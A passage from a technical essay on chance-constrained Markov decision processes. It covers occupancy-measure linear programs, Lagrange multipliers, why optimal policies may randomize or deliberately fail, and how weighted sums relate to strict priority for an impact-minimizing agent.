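Listing every plan quickly becomes impractical when an agent acts step by step. Even 10 situations with 4 actions in each give 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic rules. The usual model is a constrained Markov decision process, which has a set of states, actions whose results are random with known probabilities, one quantity to optimize, and limits on the expected totals of other quantities.

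The way around the listing is to describe a policy by how often it does each thing. Let x(i, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state i during a run. These numbers form the policy's occupancy measure. They have to balance, because the agent can act in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there:

Σₐ x(i, a) = (probability of starting in i) + Σⱼ,ₐ x(j, a) · (probability that a in j leads to i).

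The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* works this out for tasks without a fixed end, where later steps count for less. It shows that any non-negative numbers x(i, a) that satisfy the balance equations belong to some policy. Dividing x(i, a) by the total for state i gives the probability that this policy takes action a there.

Expected impact is the sum of x(i, a) times the impact of each action, and the success probability is the expected number of arrivals in a "task done" end state. Both are linear in x, as are the balance equations, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many thousands of variables. If there is only one decision, among the six plans, x is the probability of each plan. The program then returns 2/7 for B, 5/7 for C and zero for the rest. It also returns the multiplier on the success constraint, 285.7, so the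 designer gets λ* without a separate calculation.

### A memory bit for "succeeded so far"

However, success often depends on the whole run. Suppose an agent has to carry a parcel through several rooms without dropping it. When it reaches the last room, its location doesn't show whether it dropped the parcel on the way. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step to find the best action in each state, then can't assign a value to the final state.

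Schmid and colleagues solve this by adding one bit to the state. The bit starts at 1 and switches permanently to 0 the first time something goes wrong, so its expected value at the end is the probability that nothing went wrong. For fixed λ, the agent receives λ at the end if the bit is still 1 and is penalized for impact along the way, which is an ordinary planning problem with twice as many states. For tasks in which the agent must reach a target and avoid certain states until then, *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) uses a memory with three values, for "failed", "still under way" and "done".

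The agent sometimes needs to keep track of more than one bit. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) deals with constraints of the form "the total cost stays within budget with probability at least 1 − δ". Under such a constraint, the agent may need to track the total cost so far, and the paper's policies may depend on such quantities.

With the memory in place, a designer can find λ* by bisection. This works because a higher price never lowers the success probability of the agent's best policy. Suppose (s, c) are the figures of the best policy at λ, and (s′, c′) those of the best policy at a higher price λ′. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own price:

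c − λs ≤ c′ − λs′ and c′ − λ′s′ ≤ c − λ′s.

Adding the two and rearranging gives (λ′ − λ)(s′ − s) ≥ 0, so s′ is at least s.

In the example, strict feasibility limits the search to values of λ between 0 and 1,500. At the midpoint, 750, the agent chooses C, which meets the threshold, so the upper end moves down to 750. The same happens at 375. At 187.5 and then 281.25 the agent chooses B, which falls short, so the lower end moves up each time. At 328.1 it chooses C. These five rounds narrow the range to between 281.25 and 328.1, and each further round halves it. The last policies on either side of λ* are B and C, and the designer mixes them to reach 0.95 exactly.

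Bisection reaches the optimum only in the limit. When there are finitely many states and actions, the method in the 2024 paper by Schmid and colleagues reaches it in finitely many computations by solving two linear programs. The first gives λ*, but its values for states other than the starting one may be wrong, so the second recomputes all the values with λ* held fixed. The method then finds the lowest-cost and the most reliable of the policies that are best at λ*, and mixes them.

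Their experiments use a simulated vehicle that moves for 15 steps on a square under random disturbances. In one task it had to reach a target with probability 0.60. The most reliable policy succeeded 88.24% of the time at a cost of 24.87, while the optimal mixture succeeded exactly 60% of the time at about half the cost, 12.55. But the planner had approximated the square by an 11 × 11 grid, and on the original continuous system the policy succeeded only 55.81% of the time. A second task had a similar shortfall, with 86.35% against a required 90%. A policy that meets the threshold exactly in the model has no margin, so errors in the model can push it below the threshold. A designer who wants 0.95 in practice should probably plan for somewhat more and accept the higher cost.

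### Giving up on purpose

A solution of this kind may sometimes fail deliberately. If the threshold for the six plans were 0.60, the best mixture would do nothing a quarter of the time and follow A otherwise. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot with a required success probability of 0.6 that behaves the same way. Its standard policy occasionally abandons the delivery to save energy and otherwise takes a long, safe route.

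To fix this, they count only the cost of successful runs, reasoning that the battery used by a crashed quadcopter doesn't matter. In their simulations, this lowers the average cost of a successful delivery from 21.8 to 19.7. They show that the new problem is also a constrained Markov decision process, with the running cost added to the state, and that strong duality still holds.

The remedy makes sense for fuel or battery use, but it would be a mistake for impact. A broom that fails to fill the cauldron can still flood the workshop, and an agent that ignores the impact of its failures has no reason to limit that impact. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that their method risks expensive failures. An impact-minimizing agent should keep the standard form, even though it then sometimes gives up. It does so because the request, "95% is enough", permits failure one time in twenty, and failing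 on purpose is often the failure with the least impact.

### Recent guarantees for probability constraints

The results above cover tasks with a fixed number of steps. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) extends them to tasks without an end, such as keeping a vehicle clear of an obstacle indefinitely. Such tasks have no last step at which to check the bit that records whether all has gone well so far. The paper therefore adds a second bit, which equals 1 only at the step of the first violation. The expected sum of this bit over all steps is the probability that a violation ever happens, so the chance constraint becomes an ordinary limit on an expected total. A third added variable tracks the discount on later costs.

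Their analysis also shows that an endless task can meet a threshold only if the chance that the first violation happens at a given step shrinks towards zero fast enough. If an agent has a constant 0.1% risk per step, its chance of having avoided a violation falls below 0.95 after 52 steps, and it eventually fails with certainty, whatever the value of the multiplier.

Cordiano and colleagues prove strong duality with the mixing argument given earlier. As printed, their strict-feasibility condition requires a policy that meets a looser constraint. This looks like a sign error, because the proof relies on a policy that meets a tighter one. They then find λ* by dual ascent, raising λ when the current policy's risk is above the limit and lowering it when the risk is below. In a simulation with an allowed collision probability of 0.1, they report that their method performs better and takes less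 computation than one that replans at every step.

They also claim that the procedure ends with a single deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint. The proof assumes that the risks of successive policies converge. With the six plans, the risks may not converge, because B and C tie at λ* and the updates can keep switching between them. The claim probably needs a further condition excluding such ties.

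Much work on learning agents limits an expected sum over the steps, such as the average fraction of time spent in unsafe states, instead of constraining a probability. Chen and colleagues point out that this can be far too lenient. An agent that is unsafe for one step in every run of 20 is safe 95% of the time but never completes a run without an unsafe step. A stricter limit on the sum can fix this. If a run has T + 1 steps and the allowed failure probability is δ, the average fraction of safe steps must be at least 1 − δ/(T + 1). The expected number of unsafe steps is then at most δ, and so is the probability of at least one unsafe step.

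This is stricter than necessary, because a run that goes wrong often goes wrong for many steps, and the sum counts each of them. Chen and colleagues bound the resulting loss in the objective by

λ̂* · δ · T/(T + 1),

where λ̂* is the optimal multiplier of the summed problem. For a single-step task T is 0 and the loss vanishes. For long tasks it can approach λ̂*δ, and this may be large, because with 100 steps and δ = 0.05 the summed constraint requires 0.9995, where prices tend to be high.

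The same expression bounds the duality gap when the agent is under the original probability constraint but chooses actions from the current state alone. The gap is zero if the agent can also remember whether it has failed and can mix policies. Adding this memory bit is therefore better where the designer can do so, and the bound is mainly useful for learning methods that can't include it.

### Setting the price while learning

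An agent that learns by trial usually starts with a poor estimate of λ*, which matters more when minimizing impact than when minimizing most other quantities. Suppose an agent learning among the six plans starts at λ = 0, and after each round λ changes by a step size times the shortfall p − s. The agent follows N in the first round and falls short by 0.95. With a step size of 10,000, λ jumps to 9,500 and the agent switches to D. Because D exceeds the threshold by only 0.049, λ falls by 490 per round, and the agent follows D for eight rounds before switching to C. With a step size of 100, the agent never chooses D, but it spends 39 rounds on B, which is below the threshold.

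Peng, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, identified this overshooting in work on car-following. With a threshold of 0.999, a perfectly safe policy exceeds it by only 0.001, so an inflated multiplier takes very long to come down. Large fixed penalties made learning oscillate, and small ones left the constraint violated. Their method sets the multiplier from the current and accumulated shortfalls, and slows or stops the accumulation while the current shortfall is large. In their experiments, this met the constraint with steadier learning and a higher reward than the older methods.

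Many earlier results, including those of Chen and colleagues, guarantee only that the policies satisfy the constraint on average over training, so the last policy, the one to be deployed, may still violate it. Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the final policy itself converges to one that is optimal and meets all the constraints. They do this by subtracting a small multiple of λ² from the Lagrangian, which stabilizes λ but introduces a bias that they bound. The proof assumes that strong duality holds, and that any policy that small changes can barely improve is already close to the best one for the current λ. The second assumption is hard to check for large neural networks. The guarantee also covers only the final policy, so an agent that learns in the real world could still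 cause a good deal of impact during training.

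## When the best policy is a random mixture of plans

For the six plans and a threshold of 0.95, the best mixture chooses B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 5/7. Its expected impact is 24.29, slightly less than the 26 of E, the best single plan. The mixture meets the threshold even though B alone does not, and it has less expected impact than E even though C alone has more. A person who asks for "95%, with as little impact as possible" may not have meant for the agent to choose between plans at random.

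### Why E never wins, and why two plans are enough

With a multiplier λ, the agent maximizes λs − c. It prefers E to B only if λ is at least 320, because E adds 0.05 of success and 16 units of impact. It prefers E to C only if λ is at most 200, because C adds a further 0.02 of success and 4 units of impact. No λ satisfies both conditions, because E lies above the line from B to C when impact is plotted against success.

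The best mixture never needs more than two plans. On a graph of impact against success probability, a mixture of three plans is a point inside the triangle whose corners are those plans. Moving the point straight down lowers the impact without changing the success probability, until the point reaches an edge of the triangle, where the mixture uses only two plans. For example, an agent that follows E half the time and the mixture of B and C otherwise has an expected impact of 25.14, which it can lower by using only B and C.

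In their 2023 paper, Schmid and colleagues give the shares for a task with one chance constraint. If the less reliable plan succeeds with probability s₁ and the more reliable one with probability s₂, the agent follows the more reliable plan with probability

(p − s₁) / (s₂ − s₁),

which is 0.05/0.07 = 5/7 here. They also state that mixing two plans can produce every combination of success and cost that any mixture can. This is too strong for a finite list of plans, because most points inside a triangle need all three corners. The best mixture always lies on the lower edge, though, so the solution to the constrained problem doesn't depend on the stronger claim.

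Each added constraint can require one more deterministic policy, so a problem with K constraints has an optimal mixture of at most K + 1 of them. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, credit this result to a 1996 paper by Feinberg and Shwartz and add that the policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. With a single constraint on success, the two policies in the mixture therefore differ only in what the agent does in one state.

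Suppose a courier robot gets a parcel for one of 40 addresses, each equally likely, and can take either an easy route or a careful one. The careful route succeeds more often but disturbs more. Under the best policy, the robot ranks the addresses by how much success the careful route adds per unit of extra impact, then uses the careful route from the top of the list down until the overall success probability reaches the threshold. At the last address needed to reach it, always taking the careful route may overshoot the threshold and never taking it may fall short, so the robot tosses a suitably weighted coin there and takes a fixed route for each of the other 39.

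It makes little difference whether the agent randomizes once at the start or along the way. Suppose a robot at a jammed door can try the handle, which works half the time, or leave. If it tosses a fair coin before each try to decide whether to try or leave, it makes 2/3 of a try on average and gets through with probability 1/3. It gets the same averages if it randomizes once at the start, with a 1/3 chance of trying until the door opens and a 2/3 chance of leaving immediately. Denardo and colleagues give the general conversion, which adjusts for how often each policy visits the state where the agent randomizes.

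### The tie at λ*

At λ* = 285.7, the scores of the six plans are as follows.

| Plan | λ*s − c | Reaches 0.95? |
|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | no |
| A | 224.57 | no |
| B | 247.14 | no |
| E | 245.43 | yes |
| C | 247.14 | yes |
| D | 85.43 | yes |

B, C and every mixture of the two tie for the highest score. An ordinary planning program that maximizes this utility will return B or C, depending on how it breaks ties. If it returns B, the agent fails one time in ten, twice as often as the designer allowed. If it returns C, the agent meets the threshold with an impact of 30, which is worse than following E. The right mixture is also optimal for this utility, but it scores no higher than B, C or any other mixture of them.

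λ* is 285.7 for every threshold between 0.90 and 0.97, so the utility function doesn't depend on where in that range the threshold falls. An agent that should succeed 91% of the time has the same utility function as one that should succeed 96% of the time. The first should follow C one time in seven and the second six times in seven, and the designer has to specify this share separately. Adjusting λ can't produce these mixtures. At λ = 285 the agent always follows B and succeeds with probability 0.90, and at λ = 286 it always follows C and succeeds with probability 0.97.

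The expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its plans, so a mixture can equal the best plan but never beat it. So if an agent needs to mix to do well, it must be indifferent between the plans it mixes.

### Why finding λ* does not solve the problem

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the reinforcement learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári argues that knowing λ* does not turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one. He gives an example with only two states, left and right.

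In the left state the agent can stay or move right, and in the right state it can only stay. Each action earns two rewards. Staying on the left earns 0 of both, staying on the right earns 1 of both, and moving from left to right earns 1 of the first and −1 of the second. The agent maximizes the first reward over a single step while keeping the expected second reward at least 0.

Suppose it starts on the left with probability 0.8. If it always moves, its expected second reward is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, which violates the condition. If it always stays, it meets the condition, but its expected first reward is only 0.2. The best policy moves a quarter of the time, which gives an expected second reward of 0 and an expected first reward of 0.4.

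The correct multiplier here is 1, which makes the combined reward for moving from left to right 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for staying. Every policy is therefore optimal for the combined reward, including the one that always moves.

An ordinary problem with one reward always has a deterministic best policy. If solving the ordinary problem at λ* were enough, the constrained problem would have a deterministic solution too. In this example it has none, because every deterministic policy either violates the condition or is worse than the best policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) also calls it "defective" to treat the constrained problem as an ordinary one by fixing the multiplier, even at its optimal value.

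Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each option with probability 1/3, Alice breaks even on average with any strategy, including always playing rock. But if she always plays rock, Bob can win by switching to paper. To prevent Bob from gaining by switching, Alice must also play each option with probability 1/3.

In the constrained problem, λ has the same role as Bob. A designer who recomputes λ will raise it if the agent settles on B, which falls short of the threshold, and lower it if the agent settles on C, which exceeds the threshold. The designer has no reason to change λ only when the policy succeeds with probability exactly 0.95, so the designer needs both the multiplier and a policy with that success probability.

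### Oscillation during learning

Learning methods often adjust the policy and the multiplier together. Because B and C tie at λ*, the policy then keeps switching between them. When λ moves in proportion to the shortfall p − s, each round with B raises it by 0.05 times the step size, and each round with C lowers it by 0.02 times the step size. For λ to stay near λ*, the agent has to follow C five times for every two times it follows B. The policies from the whole training run together form the right mixture, but the last policy, which the designer would naturally deploy, is either B or C.

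Szepesvári simulated a similar problem with one state and two actions, in which the agent must choose the costly action at least half the time. When he updated the multiplier slowly and the policy quickly, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. Nearly all the learning papers he had seen that use two speeds set them this way. When he reversed the speeds, the policy approached the correct 50%, though slowly and with some oscillation.

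*ReLOAD* (2023) also gives an informal argument that oscillation occurs at intermediate thresholds. If the threshold is so low that every policy meets it, λ only falls, and if no policy can exceed it, λ only rises. In both cases one of the two quantities eventually dominates, so the agent does not oscillate between them.

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows the same oscillation for a widely used method on a two-action problem. The usual guarantees cover only the average over training, so a designer who relies on them has to store every intermediate policy and draw one at random, and any single draw may violate the constraint badly. With the six plans, a designer who draws once and installs the result in every copy of the agent has a 2/7 chance of giving all of them plan B.

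They fix this by adding a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. The bonus makes the best policy unique for each λ and lets it change smoothly as λ changes. For the six plans with a bonus weight of 1, the multiplier is about 298.8, and the policy chooses B 26% of the time, C 65% and E 9%. This policy succeeds exactly 95% of the time with an expected impact of 24.44, which is 0.15 higher than without the bonus. The bonus also gives every plan some probability, even D, though D's share here is vanishingly small. A designer should therefore keep the bonus small compared with the differences in impact.

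Lu and colleagues prove that their method's final policy converges, without the common assumption that the agent may start in any state. For the fastest of their versions without a separate inner loop, the number of policy updates grows roughly as 1/ε³·⁵ for an error of ε. Cutting the error tenfold may therefore take about 3,000 times as many updates.

Another approach keeps updating the multipliers after training. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. Choosing evenly between the allowed moves achieves this, but no fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees it. They train a policy that takes the multipliers as inputs, and the agent keeps updating them while it works, so the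 weight on a neglected region grows until the agent goes there. They prove that in the long run the agent almost surely meets its requirements and comes close to the best possible result.

With the six plans, this would produce the two-to-five alternation between B and C without a coin flip. But it only makes sense for an agent that does the same kind of task many times. An agent that has to paint only one car can't average over repeated tasks, so it would follow whichever plan its starting multiplier happened to favour.

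### What the agent loses if it may not randomize

If the agent must follow a single plan, strong duality fails, and the multiplier method's lower bound is 1.71 below the lowest impact the agent can achieve. This duality gap depends heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold p | Best single plan | Its impact | Impact of best mixture | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | E | 26 | 12.86 | 13.14 |
| 0.95 | E | 26 | 24.29 | 1.71 |
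| 0.96 | C | 30 | 27.14 | 2.86 |
| 0.97 | C | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.98 | D | 200 | 88.62 | 111.38 |

Szepesvári shows that the loss from using only deterministic policies can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy. In his two-state example, suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.51. The best policy almost always moves and gets 0.98 of the first reward. The only deterministic policy that meets the condition always stays and gets 0.49, and no policy in the example does worse.

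Computing the best single plan also becomes much harder when a task has many steps. In the courier example, a robot that isn't allowed to toss a coin at the last address might need the careful route at a different set of addresses. There are 2⁴⁰ possible sets, or about a trillion. Choosing among them is a version of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable items that fit in a bag of limited capacity. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

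*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) summarizes earlier results showing that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard with one constraint. With two constraints, it is NP-hard even to find a deterministic policy that meets both.

Szepesvári's post explains a proof by Eugene Feinberg of the second kind of result. The proof uses a map of N towns joined by one-way roads, where an agent chooses one road out of each town. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves its home town, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. If it returns home every m steps, its total is 1/(1 − 2⁻ᵐ), which is about 1.14 for m = 3 and 1.001 for m = 10. Two constraints then require the total to be at least 1/(1 − 2⁻ᴺ) and at most 1/(1 − 2⁻ᴺ). Only a route that visits every town exactly once before returning home meets both, and finding such a route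 is a classic NP-hard problem.

The problem becomes easier to solve if the agent may miss the constraint slightly. McMahan's algorithm gives the agent an allowance of the limited quantity at the start, and at each step the agent decides how much to pass on to each situation that might come next. The algorithm rounds these amounts to multiples of a small unit so that there are few enough to search. It runs in polynomial time and returns a policy that does at least as well on the objective as the best policy that meets the constraint. The returned policy may miss the constraint by a small amount ε. According to McMahan, this is the first polynomial-time algorithm with any guarantee for chance constraints, and for deterministic policies under several constraints on expected totals.

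For the six plans and ε = 0.005, this would guarantee an impact of at most 26 with a success probability of at least 0.945. A designer who needs a success probability of at least 0.95 has to set the threshold at 0.955, and the guarantee is then relative to C, which has an impact of 30. For a single constraint, the proven bound on the running time grows with the sixth power of the number of states and the seventh power of the number of steps. The result is therefore mostly of theoretical interest for large tasks.

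### Failing on purpose

The mixture of B and C can seem harmless because both plans are serious attempts at the task. Randomizing looks worse with two smaller sets of plans.

Suppose an agent must paint a car with probability at least 0.95. It can either paint the car with certainty, at an impact of 10, or do nothing, at an impact of 0. The best policy paints the car with probability 0.95 and otherwise does nothing, for an expected impact of 9.5. The agent therefore deliberately fails one time in twenty, even though it could always succeed, to reduce expected impact by 0.5.

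The owner presumably chose 95% to excuse bad luck and to keep the agent from taking extreme precautions, and neither reason applies here. The departure from the owner's intent comes from allowing mixtures, not from the Lagrange multiplier. The two-step goal also gives no credit beyond 0.95, so an agent with that goal makes the same choice if it may randomize. If it may follow only single plans, it paints the car every time.

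Schmid and colleagues similarly conclude that chance-constrained control in general leads the controller to "deliberately fail" on constraints, because safety and cost count only on average over endless repetitions. They consider the formulation suited to applications that return to the same starting point after each run, repeat indefinitely, and have constraints that no longer matter once the agent has violated them. An agent that does thousands of small jobs for one client comes close to meeting these conditions, but an agent with a single important job does not.

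Schmid and colleagues also show that an optimal policy can give up on the constraint without randomizing. In their fishery example, a manager wants to catch as much fish as possible over 100 steps while keeping the stock above a limit throughout with probability at least 0.75. When the stock comes close to collapse, the optimal policy catches whatever is left, because falling below the limit counts as one failure however far the stock falls. An older method, which penalizes every step below the limit, produces a policy that is more cautious at first but deliberately collapses the stock near the end, when few steps remain to be penalized. It also catches less, 121.69 units against 130.13. Schmid and colleagues therefore doubt that a constant penalty for failure solves the problem.

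When the agent minimizes impact, giving up usually has less impact than this, but the agent will tend to give up on the jobs that are hardest to do with little impact.

### The drastic plan one time in six

In the other menu, a gentle plan succeeds with probability 0.94 at an impact of 10, and a drastic plan succeeds with certainty at an impact of 1,000. The gentle plan misses the threshold by one percentage point, so the agent follows the drastic plan with probability 1/6, which raises its chance of success to 0.94 + 0.06/6 = 0.95. Its expected impact is 10 × 5/6 + 1,000 × 1/6 = 175, and λ* is 16,500.

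The mixture has a much lower expected impact than the drastic plan, which an agent limited to single plans would take every time. But most people who ask for 95% would probably accept 94% here rather than add 165 units of impact to gain one more percentage point.

The average is also misleading, because no run has an impact close to 175. If an impact of 1,000 means a flooded workshop, each run has a one-in-six chance of flooding it. A tester who watched ten runs would have a 16% chance of seeing only the gentle plan and might conclude that the agent is harmless.

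### Is randomizing worth it?

Apart from the lower average impact, the best argument for randomizing is that it makes the agent less sensitive to small errors. If the threshold rises from 0.97 to 0.971, an agent limited to single plans jumps from an impact of 30 to 200, while the expected impact of the best mixture rises by only about 5.9. Randomizing also reduces the harm from underestimating E and C, which would make an agent limited to single plans switch to D. An agent that can randomize and wrongly puts both success probabilities at 0.949 has an expected impact of 29.48 instead of 200, although the error of 0.001 still makes it follow D 2% of the time and E the rest. Mixtures are also much easier to compute, and they let λ* be interpreted as the rate at which the minimum expected impact rises with the threshold.

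Szepesvári objects that it is often too hard to persuade people to accept randomization. If a die decides what each visitor to a website sees, people will ask who is accountable, whether anyone can reproduce the result and how to explain it. He thinks carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers could help with reproducing results, but the problems of accountability and explanation would remain. These problems seem worse for an agent that sometimes takes a drastic plan, since the person harmed would learn that a harmless plan was available and that a random draw had selected the drastic one.

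The 95% chance of success also applies only before the agent draws a plan. Once it has drawn B, its chance of success is 90%, and an owner who asks then how reliable it is should be told 90%. Mixing seems fine when the owner cares about the average over many small, independent and reversible tasks, but for one important task, the expected reduction in impact has to be large to outweigh these objections.

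### Three ways to restrict the mixture

**Allowing only deterministic plans** ends the deliberate failure in the car example, and in the running example it gives E at a cost of 1.71. It does much worse in the example with the gentle and the drastic plan, because the agent now takes the drastic plan every time. It also brings back the hard computation and the sudden jumps.

A ban on randomized policies is also easy to get around, because a deterministic policy can depend on anything the agent observes, including things unrelated to the task. An agent that skips the job whenever the clock shows certain digits is in effect randomizing. The courier robot could instead refuse to deliver to the 5% of addresses where delivery has the most impact. The people at those addresses would then never get a parcel, which seems less fair than a lottery.

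A common shortcut is to train a policy with randomness and then turn the randomness off. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports good results with this on control tasks. The shortcut is riskier when the agent chooses from a short list of plans. At a threshold of 0.92, the best mixture follows B five times in seven, so an agent that keeps only its most likely plan always follows B and misses the threshold.

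A designer can limit the worst plan in the mixture by excluding any plan with an expected impact above some cap, say 100. The drastic plan is then unavailable, no mixture reaches the 0.95 success threshold, and the agent uses its fallback. If the fallback is to report to a person, that person learns that a plan with a 94% chance of success and an impact of 10 is available, and will probably accept it.

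A cap on impact doesn't stop the agent from doing nothing one time in twenty. To prevent this, the designer can also require every plan in the mixture to have a minimum success probability, say 0.90. This minimum has to be below the overall threshold, because mixing can't reduce impact if every plan must reach the threshold.

| Rule | Six plans | Sure plan or nothing | Gentle or drastic plan |
|---|---|---|---|
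| Any mixture | 24.29 | 9.5, fails on purpose 5% of the time | 175, drastic one time in six |
| Single plans only | 26 | 10 | 1,000, always drastic |
| Mixtures, impact cap of 100 | 24.29 | 9.5, fails on purpose 5% of the time | no solution, uses the fallback |
| Mixtures, success floor of 0.90 | 24.29 | 10 | 175, drastic one time in six |
| Mixtures, cap and floor | 24.29 | 10 | no solution, uses the fallback |

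Combining the cap and the floor works best here, but the designer has to choose two more numbers. The cap is harder to choose because impact has no natural unit. B also only just meets the floor, so if the floor were 0.91, the best remaining choice would be E and mixing would no longer help.

A cap on a plan's expected impact still allows the plan to cause a rare disaster. Stricter constraints limit the actual impact of every run, which McMahan calls almost-sure constraints, or the running total at every moment, which he calls anytime constraints. The agent must then remember how much impact it has had so far, as well as whether it has failed. Finding a policy that satisfies such constraints is NP-hard, even if the agent may randomize. McMahan's approximation also works for these constraints if the designer can accept a small overrun of the impact limit.

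The rule could forbid deliberate failure by barring any action that makes success impossible when another action would keep it possible. This stops the agent from doing nothing in the car example. But an agent can satisfy the rule with an attempt that has a 0.1% chance of success, so the designer would need to set a minimum success probability here as well.

A more serious drawback is that the rule forbids giving up even when the designer would want it. Suppose a robot delivering a parcel finds the road blocked and can get through only by knocking down a wall. A 95% threshold lets it turn back, as long as such cases are rare enough, but a rule against deliberate failure forces it to knock down the wall. A designer who adopts the rule should therefore also cap impact and let the cap take precedence.

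## Strict priority as the limit of a shrinking weight on impact

With a multiplier λ, the agent maximizes λs − c. Dividing by λ doesn't change its choices, so this is equivalent to maximizing s − εc, where ε = 1/λ is the weight on impact. If ε is tiny, success should decide nearly everything, and impact should matter only between plans that are about equally reliable. This resembles strict priority, and for some sets of plans it gives exactly the same choice.

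### How small the weight has to be

For the six plans, the choice changes at four values of ε.

| Weight ε | Plan with the highest s − εc | Success probability | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.2 | N | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0167 to 0.2 | A | 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.0035 to 0.0167 | B | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.00017 to 0.0035 | C | 0.97 | 30 |
| below 0.00017 | D | 0.999 | 200 |

Strict priority without a cap also chooses D, so the two rules agree for any ε below 0.00017.

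The same holds for any finite set of plans. Let s\* be the highest success probability in the set and c\* the lowest impact among the plans that have it. Strict priority chooses the plan (s\*, c\*), so the weighted sum must rank that plan above every other to make the same choice.

1. A plan with success probability s\* and a higher impact scores lower for every positive ε.
2. A less reliable plan whose impact is c\* or more also scores lower for every positive ε.
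3. A less reliable plan with impact c below c\* scores lower if s\* − εc\* > s − εc, which means ε < (s\* − s)/(c\* − c).
4. Each of these ratios is positive and there are finitely many of them, so the smallest one is positive. Any ε below it gives the strict-priority choice.

The ratios are 0.0050 for N, 0.0010 for A, 0.00052 for B, 0.00028 for E and 0.00017 for C, so C's ratio is the upper limit on ε. A designer without the full list can use a cruder rule. If the best success probability beats the next best by at least δ, and no impact exceeds M, then any ε below δ/M works. Here δ/M is 0.029/200 = 0.000145. Allowing mixtures doesn't change the result, because a mixture's score is an average of the plans' scores and can't exceed D's.

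Operations researchers call strict priority "preemptive", and they have studied weights that reproduce it for over forty years. *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (Sherali, 1982) covers how to characterize and compute such weights. *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (Sherali and Soyster, 1983) examines how strict priority relates to weighting and gives counterexamples. A common practice is to use powers of a large constant as the weights. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) gives each objective B times the weight of the next one down. Even with B = 2, the smallest whole number that gives the objectives different weights, this produced the strict-priority solution for every test problem solved within the time limit. That result is encouraging for similar problems, but it doesn't guarantee that B = 2 will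 work for them.

A guarantee exists for linear programs, which is the form that tasks with many steps take when the unknowns are how often the agent takes each action. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, show that, when all the data are whole numbers, a weighted sum has exactly the same solutions as the strict-priority problem if each objective outweighs the next by a factor N of at least

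3 · Δ(A) · (largest sum of absolute coefficients in any one objective).

A is the matrix of constraint coefficients, and Δ(A) is the largest absolute value of the determinant of any square submatrix of A. The formula doesn't use the right-hand sides of the constraints, whereas the weights in earlier results of this type depended on them. In a step-by-step task, the right-hand sides contain the starting position and the threshold, so the same weight works for all starting positions and thresholds. The weight still depends on the environment, because A contains the probabilities of moving between states and the objectives contain the impacts.

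For the six plans, Δ(A) is 1. Measured in thousandths, the success probabilities add up to 4,619, which is more than the impacts' total of 270, so N must be at least 13,857. The corresponding ε is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, roughly 2,400 times smaller than necessary.

Choosing a very small ε to be safe weakens the secondary goal of minimizing impact. If the agent's estimate of a success probability is off by 0.001, that error counts as much as 10 units of impact when ε is 0.0001, and as much as 100,000 units when ε is 10⁻⁸. Rounding can also hide differences in impact. In the common 32-bit format, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so with ε = 10⁻⁸ a difference of one or two units of impact may disappear.

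The designer can avoid the weight by first finding the best achievable success, then minimizing impact among the policies that achieve it. *Linear lexicographic optimization and preferential bidding system* (2022) describes such sequential methods and weights as the two main approaches. Sequential methods suit planning with a known model, but a learning agent that works from a single reward signal can't use them directly.

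### No weight works for every set of plans

Suppose a seventh plan, G, becomes available, with a success probability of 0.9991 and an impact of 10,000. Strict priority switches to G because its success probability is 0.0001 higher. The weighted sum also switches to G only if ε is below 0.0001/9,800, or about 10⁻⁸. With ε = 0.0001, which was small enough for the first six plans, G scores 0.9991 − 1 = −0.0009 and ranks below doing nothing.

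The designer can't fix this by choosing ε more carefully. For any positive ε, the two rules will disagree about a plan that is more reliable than the current best by δ and has more than δ/ε extra impact. The weighted sum accepts at most 1/ε units of extra impact per unit of success probability, while strict priority has no such limit. I think the weighted sum is better for safety, because few people would want an agent that chooses G.

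Even with the set of plans fixed, the weighted sum and strict priority can choose the same best plan from the original six but rank mixtures of those plans differently. For example, a mixture that follows D 96% of the time and does nothing otherwise succeeds with probability 0.95904 at an impact of 192. Strict priority ranks this mixture above E. With ε = 0.0001, the weighted sum gives the mixture 0.9398 and E 0.9474, so it ranks E higher. Lowering ε to 0.00005 makes the weighted sum rank the mixture higher too, but if the mixture follows D 95.1% of the time instead of 96%, ε has to be below 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the two rankings to agree.

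There are two claims here that are easy to confuse:

- For each pair of lotteries, there is some ε below which the weighted sum ranks that pair as strict priority does. This is true.
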